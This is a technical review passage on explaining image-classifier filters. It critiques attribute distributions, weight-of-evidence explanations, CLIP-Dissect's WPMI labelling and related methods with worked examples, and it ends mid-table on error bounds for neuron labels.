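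Guo and Farrell think the poor quality of the Seaside Sparrow photograph activated filters for blue heads and blue crowns by mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the sentence alone can't establish it. A filter for blue heads presumably has a large weight for Blue Grosbeak, so even a faint response could put "blue head" on the list. Testing the explanation would require comparing the filter's activation on this photograph with its usual level on Seaside Sparrows, and ideally degrading some sharp photographs of the species to see whether the activation rises.

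A bird expert told the researchers that the network's classification of the flycatcher was right and the dataset's label was wrong. This is the most useful of the three results, because anyone can check it by looking at the photograph. About 4% of the class labels in CUB-200-2011 are incorrect, according to Van Horn and co-authors, whom Guo and Farrell cite. ResNet-50 misclassified 18.4% of the images in Guo and Farrell's experiments, so wrong labels could account for about a fifth of its apparent mistakes. Even for the flycatcher, the explanation for the label includes a red crown, which Yellow-bellied Flycatchers don't have.

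### Evidence against a class

Filter 2 in the warbler example lowers the score by 0.5, and 80% of its distribution is on "black throat". It therefore provides some evidence against a warbler, most naturally described as a black throat. The formula cannot represent this evidence because probabilities cannot be negative.

If we drop filter 2, as above, "black throat" keeps its 0.10 from the other filters and counts as a small reason for the warbler. If we keep the minus sign, the three totals are 2.5, 1.0 and 0. The zero for "black throat" is the sum of 0.4 in favour and 0.4 against, so it doesn't mean that the attribute is irrelevant. If filter 2 were twice as active, "black throat" would have a total of −0.4 and a "probability" of −0.13.

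If the unspecified normalization function is a softmax, every weight is positive, so filter 2 gets a weight of about 0.025 in favour of the warbler, and filter 3, which contributes nothing, gets a larger one. The distortion would grow in a full ResNet-50. If the other 2,044 filters also contributed nothing, about 99% of the weight would go to filters with no effect on the score.

Keeping signed totals instead of probabilities would solve most of this. A deeper problem is that the sign of a single contribution depends on an arbitrary baseline. Suppose we add 1 to filter 2's weight for all 200 species. Every species' score rises by 0.5, but the network's probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Yet filter 2's contribution to the warbler's score goes from −0.5 to 0.

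In practice, training often includes a penalty on large weights, which tends to pull each filter's weights towards an average of zero over the classes. A contribution then roughly compares one class with the average class. Differences between two classes don't need this assumption, because any shared shift cancels:

S_c − S_d = Σ_k F_k × (w_kc − w_kd) + a constant.

Weighting each filter's description by F_k × (w_kc − w_kd) would therefore explain specifically why the network scored class c above class d. A filter that supports both sparrows equally would get zero weight, and a filter that counts against class d would appear as a reason for class c.

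### The product sign again

The later text replaces the sum over filters with a product, as it did with the sum over images:

P(t | x, c) ∝ Π_k P(t | f_k) × P(f_k | x, c).

Here the change removes the image from the explanation. The factors P(f_k | x, c) don't depend on the attribute, so they cancel when the results are scaled to sum to one. This leaves only the product of the filters' distributions, which is the same for every image and every class.

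For example, suppose filter 1 assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "yellow crown" and 0.2 to "black throat", while filter 2 assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. The weights of filters 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.1 for one photograph, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. With a sum, the probability of "yellow crown" is 0.75 for the first photograph and 0.35 for the second. With a product, it is 0.63 for both.

Guo and Farrell almost certainly used a sum, because they print different explanations for different birds and describe the step as marginalizing over the filters, which means summing. A product can work if the filters' weights become exponents, as in Π_k P(t | f_k)^(a_k), because a weight then changes how strongly its filter separates the attributes. A negative exponent would even count against an attribute. But an inactive filter would have an exponent of zero and contribute a factor of one, so its inactivity would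 still not affect the result.

### Explaining away

In the first version of the preprint, Guo and colleagues argue that when a filter responds to both blue heads and black heads, other filters resolve the ambiguity. If a second filter responds only to blue heads and both are active, the head is probably blue. If only the first is active, the head is probably black, so the second filter's inactivity is informative. They call this an "Explain-Away Mechanism".

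In probability theory, the term refers specifically to a pattern of inference about an effect with several possible causes (Druzdzel, 2013, *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*). Once we observe the effect, anything that makes one cause more probable makes the others less probable.

For example, suppose a filter responds to yellow crowns and yellow breasts. Each occurs in 20% of photographs, independently of the other, and has an 80% chance of activating the filter when present. The filter also fires in 5% of cases for other reasons. If the filter fires, the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.20 to 0.51. If we then learn that the bird has a yellow breast, the probability of a yellow crown falls to 0.23, because the breast is enough to account for the activation.

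Explaining away doesn't happen with every filter. For two causes A and B that are independent beforehand and an effect E, it requires that

P(E | both) × P(E | neither) < P(E | only A) × P(E | only B).

*Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) shows that this type of condition holds for a "noisy OR", in which each cause has its own chance of producing the effect, as in the yellow-bird example. The opposite can happen when the causes work together. Combustion needs both flammable material and a source of ignition, so once we see smoke, finding one makes the other more probable. Similarly, a filter that fires only when crown and breast are both yellow would make each attribute evidence for the other. Druzdzel adds that the original condition is insufficient when the effect has other, unobserved causes, and gives a stronger condition. Filters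 in a trained network nearly always have such causes.

The reasoning about blue and black heads is sound, but the weighted sum doesn't implement it. If filter A gives "blue head" and "black head" 0.5 each, filter B gives "blue head" 1.0, and both filters contribute equally, the sum gives blue 0.75 and black 0.25, as Guo and colleagues would want. If B is inactive, its weight is zero and the sum gives each colour 0.5, the same as A alone, even though B's inactivity should favour black.

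"Black head" stays at 0.5 however many inactive blue-head filters are added, because a weighted average can't be higher than its highest input.

A likelihood model gets the right answer because, unlike the weighted sum, it includes a probability for a filter not firing. Suppose the two head colours are equally common, A fires equally often for both, and B fires with probability 0.9 for a blue head and 0.1 for a black one. If B does not fire, the likelihoods are 0.1 for blue and 0.9 for black, so the posterior for "black head" is 0.9. If B fires, that posterior is 0.1.

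### Weight of evidence

The quantity that does this bookkeeping is the weight of evidence. For evidence e and two competing hypotheses h and h', it is

log P(e | h) / P(e | h').

A positive weight of evidence favours h, a negative one favours h', and zero means the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, adding the weight of evidence to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the posterior odds. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credits the statistician I. J. Good with popularizing it.

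In the example, B not firing has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in favour of black over blue, and B firing has a weight of −2.2. Filter A has a weight of zero whether or not it fires. In the tutorial that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wrote for users, weights between 1.15 and 2.3 count as "substantial" evidence, weights up to 4.61 as "strong" and anything higher as "decisive".

In the two-by-two table for black throats, the unit fired on 40 of 100 birds with a black throat and on 10 of 900 without one. Its firing therefore has a weight of ln(0.400/0.011) = 3.6 in favour of a black throat. When the unit doesn't fire, the weight is only −0.5, because it also fails to fire on 60% of birds with black throats. Starting from prior odds of 1 to 9, these weights give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.06, which equal the shares in the table.

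Weights from several filters add up, but each weight must be calculated given the responses of the earlier filters. If a second filter were an exact copy of the first, adding its weight of 3.6 a second time would raise the probability of a black throat from 0.80 to 0.993, although the copy provides no new information. The correct weight for the second filter is the log ratio of the probabilities of its response with and without a black throat, given the first filter's response. For a copy, this weight is zero. Naive Bayes avoids this complication by assuming that the filters are independent given the attribute, but it produces overconfident probabilities. The overconfidence can be large because real filters overlap a good deal.

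### Explaining a classifier with weight of evidence

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use the measure one step further along, to explain why a model chose one class over others. The evidence is then the input and the hypotheses are classes. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the input into a manageable number of groups, such as patches of an image or related medical symptoms.
2. Divide the possible classes into a set that contains the predicted class and a set to rule out, such as viral and bacterial diseases.
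3. Show the prior log odds of the two sets, the weight of evidence from each group, and the total.
4. Repeat with the remaining classes until only the predicted class is left.

If each round removes about half of the classes, narrowing 200 bird species to one takes about eight rounds. One can also hide the groups whose weight is between −2 and 2, following a rule of thumb from Good.

An earlier version of the method shows why it helps to display evidence both for and against a decision. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) explain a prediction that a breast tumour is malignant. The prior odds and the radius and area of the cells count slightly against malignancy, but concavity and compactness count strongly in favour. The decision-attribute distribution would have had to omit the evidence against malignancy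 or present it as support.

The classifier in that example already computes P(input | class). A network such as ResNet-50 computes only P(class | input), so the method needs a separate model of P(input | class). For handwritten digits, the 2019 version fits a neural density model, which estimates how probable a given image patch is for each class, and uses it to explain why a network assigned more probability to 4 or 9 than to 3 or 7. Photographs are much harder to model than small digits, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that the method's use for images is "currently limited". They tested accuracy on data constructed to satisfy the fitted model's assumptions, so the test doesn't show how large the errors are when those assumptions fail.

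Another approach would be to read the weights of evidence directly from the network's last layer. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that each feature's weight of evidence is its value times its coefficient, provided that the features do not interact and the model's constant equals the prior log odds. By analogy, F_k × (w_kc − w_kd) would be filter k's weight of evidence for class c over class d.

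But that makes every silent filter contribute zero again. Suppose a filter has an average activation of 2 and a weight difference of 1.5. If we measure its activation from the average instead of from zero, its silence contributes −3.0, and the model's constant rises by 3.0 to compensate, so the network's output stays the same. We therefore can't use the last layer alone to determine how much a filter's silence contributes. We need a model of how often the filter is silent for each class.

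Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, went further and replaced the network's last layer. They worked with 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic groups. One of their systems scores a lesion on named attributes, such as "irregular pigmentation", and computes each attribute's weight of evidence for and against a diagnosis. Built on a ResNet-50, it reached an F1 score (a balance of missed cases and false alarms) of 73.1, compared with 77.1 for the original network. Built on a ResNeXt-50, it reached 79.5, compared with 80.3 for the original.

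These differences are small next to the variation between runs, and the test set had only 140 images. Using weight of evidence evidently reduces accuracy very little here. However, the explanation applies to the new classifier and not to the network it replaced, which may have reached the same diagnoses for other reasons. The implementation also uses naive Bayes, so related attributes can count more than once. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar rule, which adds up the weights for each diagnosis and chooses the one with the highest total. The chosen diagnosis is sure to be the most probable one only if all diagnoses are equally common. The species in CUB-200-2011 are nearly so, but skin diseases in a clinic are not.

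### Whether people can use it

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners while they used the 2021 tool. The participants spent about 40 minutes on a tutorial, then answered questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten had trouble with prior probabilities, and most ignored or misused them. Some confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative input value, and two of them gave wrong answers as a result.

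Most participants still answered the main questions correctly, and seven did so when they had to explain how the model had ruled out other categories. One called the step-by-step format a "story of how the prediction was made". The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can show that practitioners can use such explanations, but not that they understand more with them than with a simple list of attributes. The confusion over minus signs matters for birds, where readers would easily mix up "evidence against a black throat" and "no black throat".

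### Using weight of evidence to check explanations

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to explanations from LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Both rely on random sampling, so they can give different scores when run twice on the same input. Conti and colleagues run a method many times, record which features rank as most important in each run, and treat the share of runs that produce a particular set as the posterior probability of that set. The prior is 1/2 for each feature in the set, so a set of two has a prior of 1/4.

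Conti and colleagues used data on Titanic passengers to test the hypothesis that sex and ticket class matter most for predicting survival. For 50 passengers, LIME gave an infinite weight of evidence in 27 cases and a finite positive one in the other 23. SHAP hardly varied between runs, and its weights were all infinite, 23 in favour of the hypothesis and 27 against it. The researchers take the cases against it as a sign that other features, such as age, matter more for some passengers.

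An infinite weight means only that every run gave the same result. If 49 of 50 runs identify the two features, the weight is ln(49 × 3) = 5.0, and if all 50 do, it is infinite. Fifty runs are too few to distinguish a method that gives the same result 99% of the time from one that always does.

Conti and colleagues also prove that when the hypothesis comes from the method's own average scores, the weight goes to infinity as the scores stop varying. The weight therefore measures repeatability, and a method that always gave the same wrong answer would get the highest possible value. Guo and Farrell's algorithm has no random step once the network and captions are fixed, so it would get an infinite weight for every sentence, including the one about the shrike's black crown.

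### Estimating attributes for a whole class

*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) describes a class in another way, using a tool called BAGEL. For each attribute and each layer, BAGEL trains a logistic regression to predict from the pooled activations whether the attribute is present. It averages the predictions over all images of a class to estimate P(attribute | class) for that layer. It then compares this estimate with how often the attribute occurs in the class, according to human labels or to CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

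This avoids two problems of the weighted sum. First, each attribute has its own probability, so "yellow crown" and "short beak" can both be close to certain. Second, the regression can give a filter a negative weight for an attribute, and it learns what an inactive filter implies from examples with and without the attribute. For the two heads, it could learn that A without B means black.

Chorna and colleagues look for attributes that are common in the layer's estimates but rare in the dataset, and vice versa. In a DenseNet-121 that distinguishes huskies from wolves, they found that "forest", "mountain" and "wood" were of the first kind. They suggest that the network may associate these backgrounds with one of the animals.

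A simpler possible explanation is that some of the apparent biases come from the regressions and not from the network. To cope with rare attributes, Chorna and colleagues train each regression as if the attribute were present in half of the images, which inflates its predictions. For an attribute that occurs in 10% of images, such a regression predicts about 0.69 where a well-calibrated one would predict 0.20. If the layer contained no information about the attribute, the prediction would be 0.5 for every image, which is enough to reach the tool's default threshold. Correcting the predictions for the attribute's true frequency would show how many of the biases remain.

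Their main test has a related weakness. It measures how many of the five attributes most biased towards a class in the dataset each method recovers, so a program that counted attributes in the dataset and never looked at the network would get a perfect score. For huskies and wolves, one version of BAGEL recovered 68% to 80% on average, depending on the network, compared with 16% to 60% for TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive a class score is to an attribute. For two species of fox, TCAV recovered all five attributes and this version of BAGEL recovered three.

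BAGEL also leaves out the class weights, which tie the filters to the decision in Guo and Farrell's formula. It can therefore report attributes that don't affect the decision, as Chorna and colleagues acknowledge. Regression and causal models of the decision itself address this problem more directly.

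## Naming filters with mutual information and vision-language models

Guo and Farrell could describe filters only with phrases that people had written about the photographs, so every new set of photographs needed new captions. Later methods replace the captions with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which can score how well any phrase matches any image. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), for example, uses CLIP.

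### Scoring phrases against images

CLIP consists of two networks. One converts an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other converts a text into a vector of the same length. Training makes the vectors of matching images and texts similar, so their inner product measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP-Dissect then takes three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every probing image and every candidate phrase.
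2. Run the same images through the classifier and record each filter's pooled activation.
3. Give each filter the phrase that best fits the images that activate it.

The default candidates are the 20,000 most common English words, and users can change them by editing a text file. The probing images need no labels and don't have to show the attribute. Oikarinen and Weng probed a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the right species for 22 of 59 bird units in the final layer, and it named two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Guo and Farrell's formula could not do this, because it gives a score of zero to any attribute that no caption mentions.

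### Weighted pointwise mutual information

Step 3 needs a definition of "best fits". For a phrase t and the set B of images that activate a filter most, the pointwise mutual information is

PMI(t; B) = log P(t | B) − log P(t).

The mutual information between a phrase and a set of images is positive when the phrase fits those images better than it fits images in general. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) used mutual information to re-rank captions, because captioning systems favoured common concepts and left out important details.

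Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, applied the idea to units in a method called MILAN. They collected 60,000 descriptions of the image regions that activate some 20,000 units, then trained a captioning network on them to estimate P(t | B). Subtracting log P(t) in full gave clumsy sentences, because it penalised common words such as "the". They therefore multiplied it by a weight, λ (lambda):

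WPMI(t; B) = log P(t | B) − λ log P(t).

With λ set to 0.2, the descriptions matched human ones more closely than descriptions chosen by P(t | B) alone. The gain in text similarity ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across four networks, with scores around 0.3.

CLIP-Dissect needs no such training, because it estimates both terms from CLIP's similarities:

- P(t | x), for a single image x, comes from multiplying the image's similarities by a constant a and applying a softmax over all phrases.
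- P(t | B) is the product of P(t | x) over the images in B. It stands for the probability that all of them show t.
- P(t) is the average of P(t | B_j) over all units j in the layer, where B_j is the set of top images for unit j.

Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the full score is

WPMI(t; B) = Σ_{x in B} log P(t | x) − λ log [average over units j of Π_{x in B_j} P(t | x)].

Oikarinen and Weng use the top 28 images, a = 2, and λ = 0.6 because these settings worked best on final-layer units, whose correct names are known.

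In the first term, the logarithm of the softmax is the similarity multiplied by a, minus a number that is the same for every phrase. With λ = 0, CLIP-Dissect would therefore choose the phrase with the highest average similarity to the 28 images.

### How λ changes the label

Suppose a layer has four filters, and B contains only two images per filter. We want to name the first filter, and CLIP gives the following probabilities. The remaining probability is spread over other phrases.

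| | Bird | Yellow head | Magnificent fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(t \| x) on each of this filter's images | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| P(t \| x) on each of the other filters' images | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| P(t \| B) for this filter | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| P(t), the average over four filters | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Score with λ = 0 | **−1.02** | −2.41 | −7.82 |
| Score with λ = 0.6 | −0.41 | **−0.30** | −2.30 |
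| Score with λ = 1 | 0 | 1.10 | **1.39** |

With λ = 0, the label is "bird", which is true of every filter's images. With λ = 0.6, it is "yellow head", as it is for any λ between about 0.56 and 0.95. With λ = 1, it is "magnificent fellow", which hardly fits the filter's images but fits other filters' images even less.

### Comparison with the Bayesian filter rule

Bayes' rule lets us rewrite the score as

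log P(B | t) + (1 − λ) log P(t) − log P(B).

The last term is the same for every phrase, so the phrase with the highest score is also the one with the highest posterior under a prior proportional to P(t)^(1−λ). This prior is P(t) when λ = 0 and uniform when λ = 1, in which case only the likelihood affects the choice. With λ = 0.6, the prior is proportional to P(t)^0.4, which still favours common phrases, but much less than P(t) does. A λ above 1 would make the prior favour rare phrases, as Guo and Farrell's IDF does.

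This explains how WPMI can penalise generic words without a prior that favours rarer ones. "Bird" has a high P(t | B) largely because it has a high P(t), and λ removes part of that advantage. The Bayesian interpretation is only approximate because the products in P(t | B) don't sum to one over the phrases.

Estimating P(t) from the other units makes a filter's label depend on what those units respond to. In a bird classifier, the top images of nearly every filter show birds, so "bird" rightly scores low. But if half the filters in a layer respond to stripes, "stripes" also scores lower, even on a filter that it describes perfectly.

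The images are not independent, since the same filter selected all of them. If 27 of the 28 show a yellow head, the last one probably does too. Multiplying over images ignores this dependence, so two nearly identical photographs count as separate evidence. We saw earlier that such products make posteriors overconfident. The problem is less serious here because CLIP-Dissect uses only the ranking of the phrases, and a small a keeps their probabilities close together.

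More importantly, Guo and Farrell's formula includes every photograph with the attribute, while WPMI uses only the images that activate a filter most. WPMI can therefore give the same label and score to a filter that fires on a tenth of yellow-headed birds as to one that fires on all of them.

### The soft version

Some filters have hundreds of images that fit their attribute and others have a handful, so a fixed set of 28 is arbitrary. SoftWPMI, the default in CLIP-Dissect, gives each image a probability q of belonging to B. An image that belongs contributes a factor of P(t | x), and one that doesn't contributes a factor of 1. The expected factor is therefore

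1 − q + q × P(t | x).

Oikarinen and Weng lower q in equal steps from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the 100th, and set it to zero for all others. They also change a to 10 and λ to 1.

A factor can no longer fall below 1 − q, so one poorly matching image can't on its own ruin a phrase's score. With 20,000 words, P(t | x) averages 1/20,000. If CLIP's vectors have length one, as is standard, then with a = 10 the probability of even a well-matched word is usually below 0.002, the smallest value of 1 − q. For such small probabilities, the change makes the logarithm of each factor close to a constant plus P(t | x) × q/(1 − q).

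The logarithm of the product is then approximately a weighted sum of probabilities, in which the top image counts about 15 times as much as the 100th. The soft version therefore adds evidence over images, like the first version of Guo and Farrell's formula. But because λ is 1, it also subtracts roughly the same sum computed for a typical unit in the layer. A word that fits every unit's images equally well therefore scores near zero, whereas summed activations would give it a large share.

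Names for final-layer units can be checked because each unit represents a known class. With ImageNet's validation images as the probing dataset and its 1,000 class names as candidates, SoftWPMI named 95.0% of the units correctly and WPMI named 87.0%. Cosine similarity between a unit's activations and a phrase's CLIP scores named only 15.9% correctly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. With CIFAR-100 as the probing dataset, SoftWPMI's accuracy fell to 46.2%.

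Hidden units are harder to name. Two evaluators compared 500 labels with each unit's top ten images and gave an average score of 0.655, where 1 means a good match and 0.5 a partial one.

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested labels by generating images from them and checking whether the unit responded more to these than to ordinary photographs. Across six networks, CLIP-Dissect's average AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, and MILAN's from 0.44 to 0.65, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Image generators struggle to draw vague labels, such as MILAN's "white areas", so the test may exaggerate the gap.

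### One phrase instead of a distribution

CLIP-Dissect scores every phrase but returns only the best one, so its output does not show near-ties, and neither does Network Dissection's. One could list the ten highest-scoring phrases, but the scores are not shares of a total.

This is useful because a low score can show that no phrase fits. Oikarinen and Weng set a minimum of 0.16, which 77.8% of the ResNet-50 units they examined exceeded. Guo and Farrell's distribution would still sum to one for the other 22%. The same minimum may not suit other settings, since scores depend on the word list and the probing images. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept the labels that scored above the average for their layer. This gives a similar number of labels in each layer of a vision transformer, but hides any real difference in how interpretable the layers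 are. Only 1,450 of the 20,000 words remained as labels in any of the networks studied.

Single phrases are also a weak basis for explaining decisions. For each image, Oikarinen and Weng found the filter that contributed most to the predicted class, then guessed the image's class from that filter's label alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.4% with Network Dissection's. Both rates are far above the 0.1% expected by chance, but the name of the most important filter usually doesn't reveal the class.

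### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

CLIP-Dissect assumes that a filter has one describable function and that the best-scoring phrase describes it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, drop both assumptions. Their method has three stages:

1. **Select.** Divide the filter's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. If the ratio is above 10, the filter has a clear preference for some images, and the method keeps its top 20.
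2. **Hypothesize.** Crop each image to the region where the filter is most active, and group the crops into clusters that look alike. For each cluster, take the two phrases with the highest average CLIP similarity.
3. **Verify.** Generate new images from each phrase with a text-to-image model. The activation rate is the share of these images that activate the filter above the level that only 1% of probing images reach. Discard phrases whose rate is below the average for all hypotheses.

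Cropping helps with a problem in Guo and Farrell's method, which attributes a filter's response to a bird's feet when the filter is responding to its head. Clustering allows a polysemantic filter to have several labels, whereas CLIP-Dissect looks for one phrase that covers all the top images.

The phrase score in the second stage is the same as WPMI with λ = 0, applied to crops, so it does not penalise generic words, and the third stage has to remove them. It often can, because few generated pictures of a "bird" would raise a yellow-head filter's activation into its top 1%. In one ResNet-18 unit, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98% and "small round beards" had 26%, although both phrases came from images that strongly activated the unit.

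Ji and colleagues report that their method has an average activation rate of 86.3% on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. This comparison overstates their method's advantage, because the method discards the below-average phrases before it computes the final average. If four phrases have rates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, discarding the lower two raises the average from 70% to 90% without improving any label.

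Without the third stage, the rate was 72.9%, so the first two stages may account for about half of the gain over CLIP-Dissect. Some of that half could come from skipping filters with no clear preference. On final-layer units, the two methods' labels were almost equally similar to the true class names. Discarding doubtful labels still helps someone who wants only reliable ones, but a fair comparison would apply the same check to CLIP-Dissect's labels.

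The activation rate estimates P(active | attribute) on generated images, so it can't detect labels that are too narrow. The hypothetical "pets" unit would pass the check for both "dog" and "cat", but the check wouldn't show whether the list of labels was complete.

### Letting a model propose the labels

CLIP-Dissect and the method of Ji and colleagues both choose labels from a fixed list, which may not contain the right phrase. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to suggest labels based on a unit's top images. These are added to a list of ImageNet class names, and a CLIP-based method then chooses from the combined list.

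They tried this with CLIP-Dissect on 200 filters of a ResNet-50, and 52 received one of the suggested labels. The filters' average activation on images generated from their labels rose from 31.1% to 36.4% of their highest activation on real images. It reached 38.9% when the model's input also included similar images that did not activate the filter.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, put the proposals in a loop and leave out CLIP:

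1. Start a scoreboard with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones.
2. Show the scoreboard to a language model and ask for a new phrase.
3. Generate five images of the phrase, and use the unit's average activation on them as the phrase's score.
4. Add the phrase to the scoreboard and repeat, ten times in all.
5. Ask for a phrase that summarises the top three, score it too, and return the phrase with the highest score.

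For one unit, the scoreboard began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop ended with "weightlifting". On average, the language model proposed the highest-scoring phrase for 25% of units. The average AUROC over six networks, measured as in CoSy, was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect.

LINE has an advantage in this test because it searches for phrases whose generated images activate the unit, and the test uses images from the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but stayed above the others. They also point out that AUROC fails some of the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. Using real photographs, they measured the correlation between a unit's activation and how well its label fits each picture, as scored by another vision-language model. LINE's average correlation was about twice CLIP-Dissect's,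 but it was only 0.047. The labels evidently describe the images that most excite a unit much better than they describe its behaviour in general.

The search may also fail to find what the unit detects within ten rounds if none of the starting names is related to it. For a polysemantic unit, the search may explore only one of the unit's attributes.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) propose labels without using any top images. The units they label are directions inside the image encoder of a vision-language model. They give the encoder a blank white image, add one direction to its internal activations, and ask the language model what the image shows. This method alone gave worse labels than showing the model the top five images with the active regions highlighted (AUROC 0.675 compared with 0.791 for Gemma 3). Combining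 the two methods raised the AUROC to 0.838. The approach needs an encoder that already feeds into a language model, so it wouldn't work directly on an ordinary bird classifier.

### What the labels inherit from the scoring model

CLIP scores the whole image, and CLIP-Dissect uses only pooled activations, so the method can't tell which part of the image a filter responded to. Oikarinen and Weng describe an early filter that probably detects stripes but was labelled "zebra", and another that probably detects blue but was labelled "underwater". The human annotators made the second mistake too. CLIP-Dissect completely missed a filter that responds to white backgrounds. Bouanani and colleagues found a similar error in a unit for spider webs, which several methods labelled "spider" because most of its top images show both.

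Testing filter names on generated images does not reliably catch these errors. Pictures of zebras have stripes, so a stripe filter would fire on them and the name "zebra" would pass the check. Exposing the mistake would require pictures of striped shirts or zebra crossings.

Vision-language models that propose labels also tend to name the most prominent object. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 directions on which the blank-image and top-image methods differed most. With highlighted top images, the model named an animal for 125 directions that the blank-image method had linked to the background. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this number to 23, which shows how much it helps to know where a unit is active. The error is presumably less common among directions in general, since these 300 were the most extreme disagreements.

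Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may fail on networks for specialised tasks, such as classifying astronomical images. The models that Bouanani and colleagues had used for everyday photographs produced generic, non-medical labels for skin lesions, so the team had to switch to a stronger model.

Birds may be another such subject. If CLIP gives "black eye stripe" and "brown eye stripe" nearly the same score on every sparrow, the choice of which name to give a filter is nearly arbitrary, even if the filter separates the two well. Before using CLIP to name filters, one could easily check for this by using the attribute labels in CUB-200-2011 to measure how well CLIP's scores separate birds that have each attribute from those that don't.

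## How much data a label needs and how stable it is

The name a filter receives also depends on which photographs are in the probing dataset. Another sample from the same source would give slightly different scores, which could change the name if two attributes score closely. A filter-attribute distribution shows how a filter's response is spread over attributes, but not how sure we can be of that spread.

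### Spread and uncertainty

Suppose every photograph that strongly activates a filter shows a bird with a blue or black head. We count the blue heads and apply Bayes' rule, assuming beforehand that every possible share of blue heads is equally probable. This gives a range that contains the true share with 95% probability.

| Activating photographs | Blue heads | Estimated share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
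| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.48 to 0.99 |

The estimated spread is the same whether 2 of 4 or 50 of 100 photographs show one colour, but with only 4 photographs, the filter could easily respond mostly to one colour. More photographs would keep narrowing the range of plausible shares around one half but wouldn't remove the spread, because the filter really does respond to both colours. With 4 of 4, the estimated spread is zero, yet the true share could be as low as 0.48.

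Guo and colleagues report only the shares. There are nearly as many attributes as photographs, so many shares probably depend on a handful of photographs. Recomputing the distribution on random resamples of the photographs would give a range for each share.

*RACE* (2026) uses ranges of this kind for neurons in language models. It computes a posterior for each neuron's average contribution and ranks neurons by the lower end of the range, which is wider when the evidence is scarce or noisy. Ranking a filter's candidate labels this way would also help. In the earlier example, "white belly" outranked "yellow head" although the filter's mean activation was 1 on 3,000 white-bellied birds and 8 on 100 yellow-headed ones. If activations vary by about 3 within each group, the lower ends are roughly 0.9 and 7.5, which puts "yellow head" first. A phrase that occurs in only one photograph would have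 a very wide range and would therefore rank low.

### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many photographs a label needs by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches possible networks for one whose output matches human labels, while labelling searches human labels for one that matches a unit's output. Because both pick the candidate with the best score on a sample, standard results about learning also apply to labelling.

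The best score in a sample tends to be too high. Suppose 1,000 attributes are unrelated to a unit and to each other, and each agrees with the unit on half of all images. In a sample of 100 images, the best-scoring attribute will typically agree with the unit on about 66. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) develops a general correction for it.

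Yan and colleagues deal with it by limiting the errors of all the attributes at once:

1. For one attribute chosen in advance, find an error r(δ) that its measured similarity to the unit exceeds with probability at most δ.
2. For a list of C attributes, use δ/C in place of δ. The chance that any attribute exceeds its limit is then at most C × δ/C = δ.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured similarity is within r(δ/C) of its true value, whichever attribute wins.

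The "true value" is the similarity over the whole population of images that the probing dataset comes from. The argument requires that the list of attributes is finite and that the images are independent random draws from that population.

The chosen label's score may be too high by up to r, and the score of the truly best attribute may be too low by up to r, so the chosen label's true similarity is at most 2r below the best available.

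For accuracy, the error is

r = √(ln(2C/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of images. With 1,000 attributes, 95% confidence and 10,000 images, ln(2C/δ) is ln(40,000) = 10.6 and r is about 0.023. The chosen label is therefore within 0.046 of the best one. For a single attribute fixed in advance, r would be 0.014, so searching a list of 1,000 less than doubles the error. With Guo and Farrell's 9,649 phrases it would be 0.025. The number of images matters much more, since halving the error takes four times as many.

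### Rare attributes

The other measures need more images because they use only some of them fully.

| Measure | Error r | With 1,000 attributes and 10,000 images |
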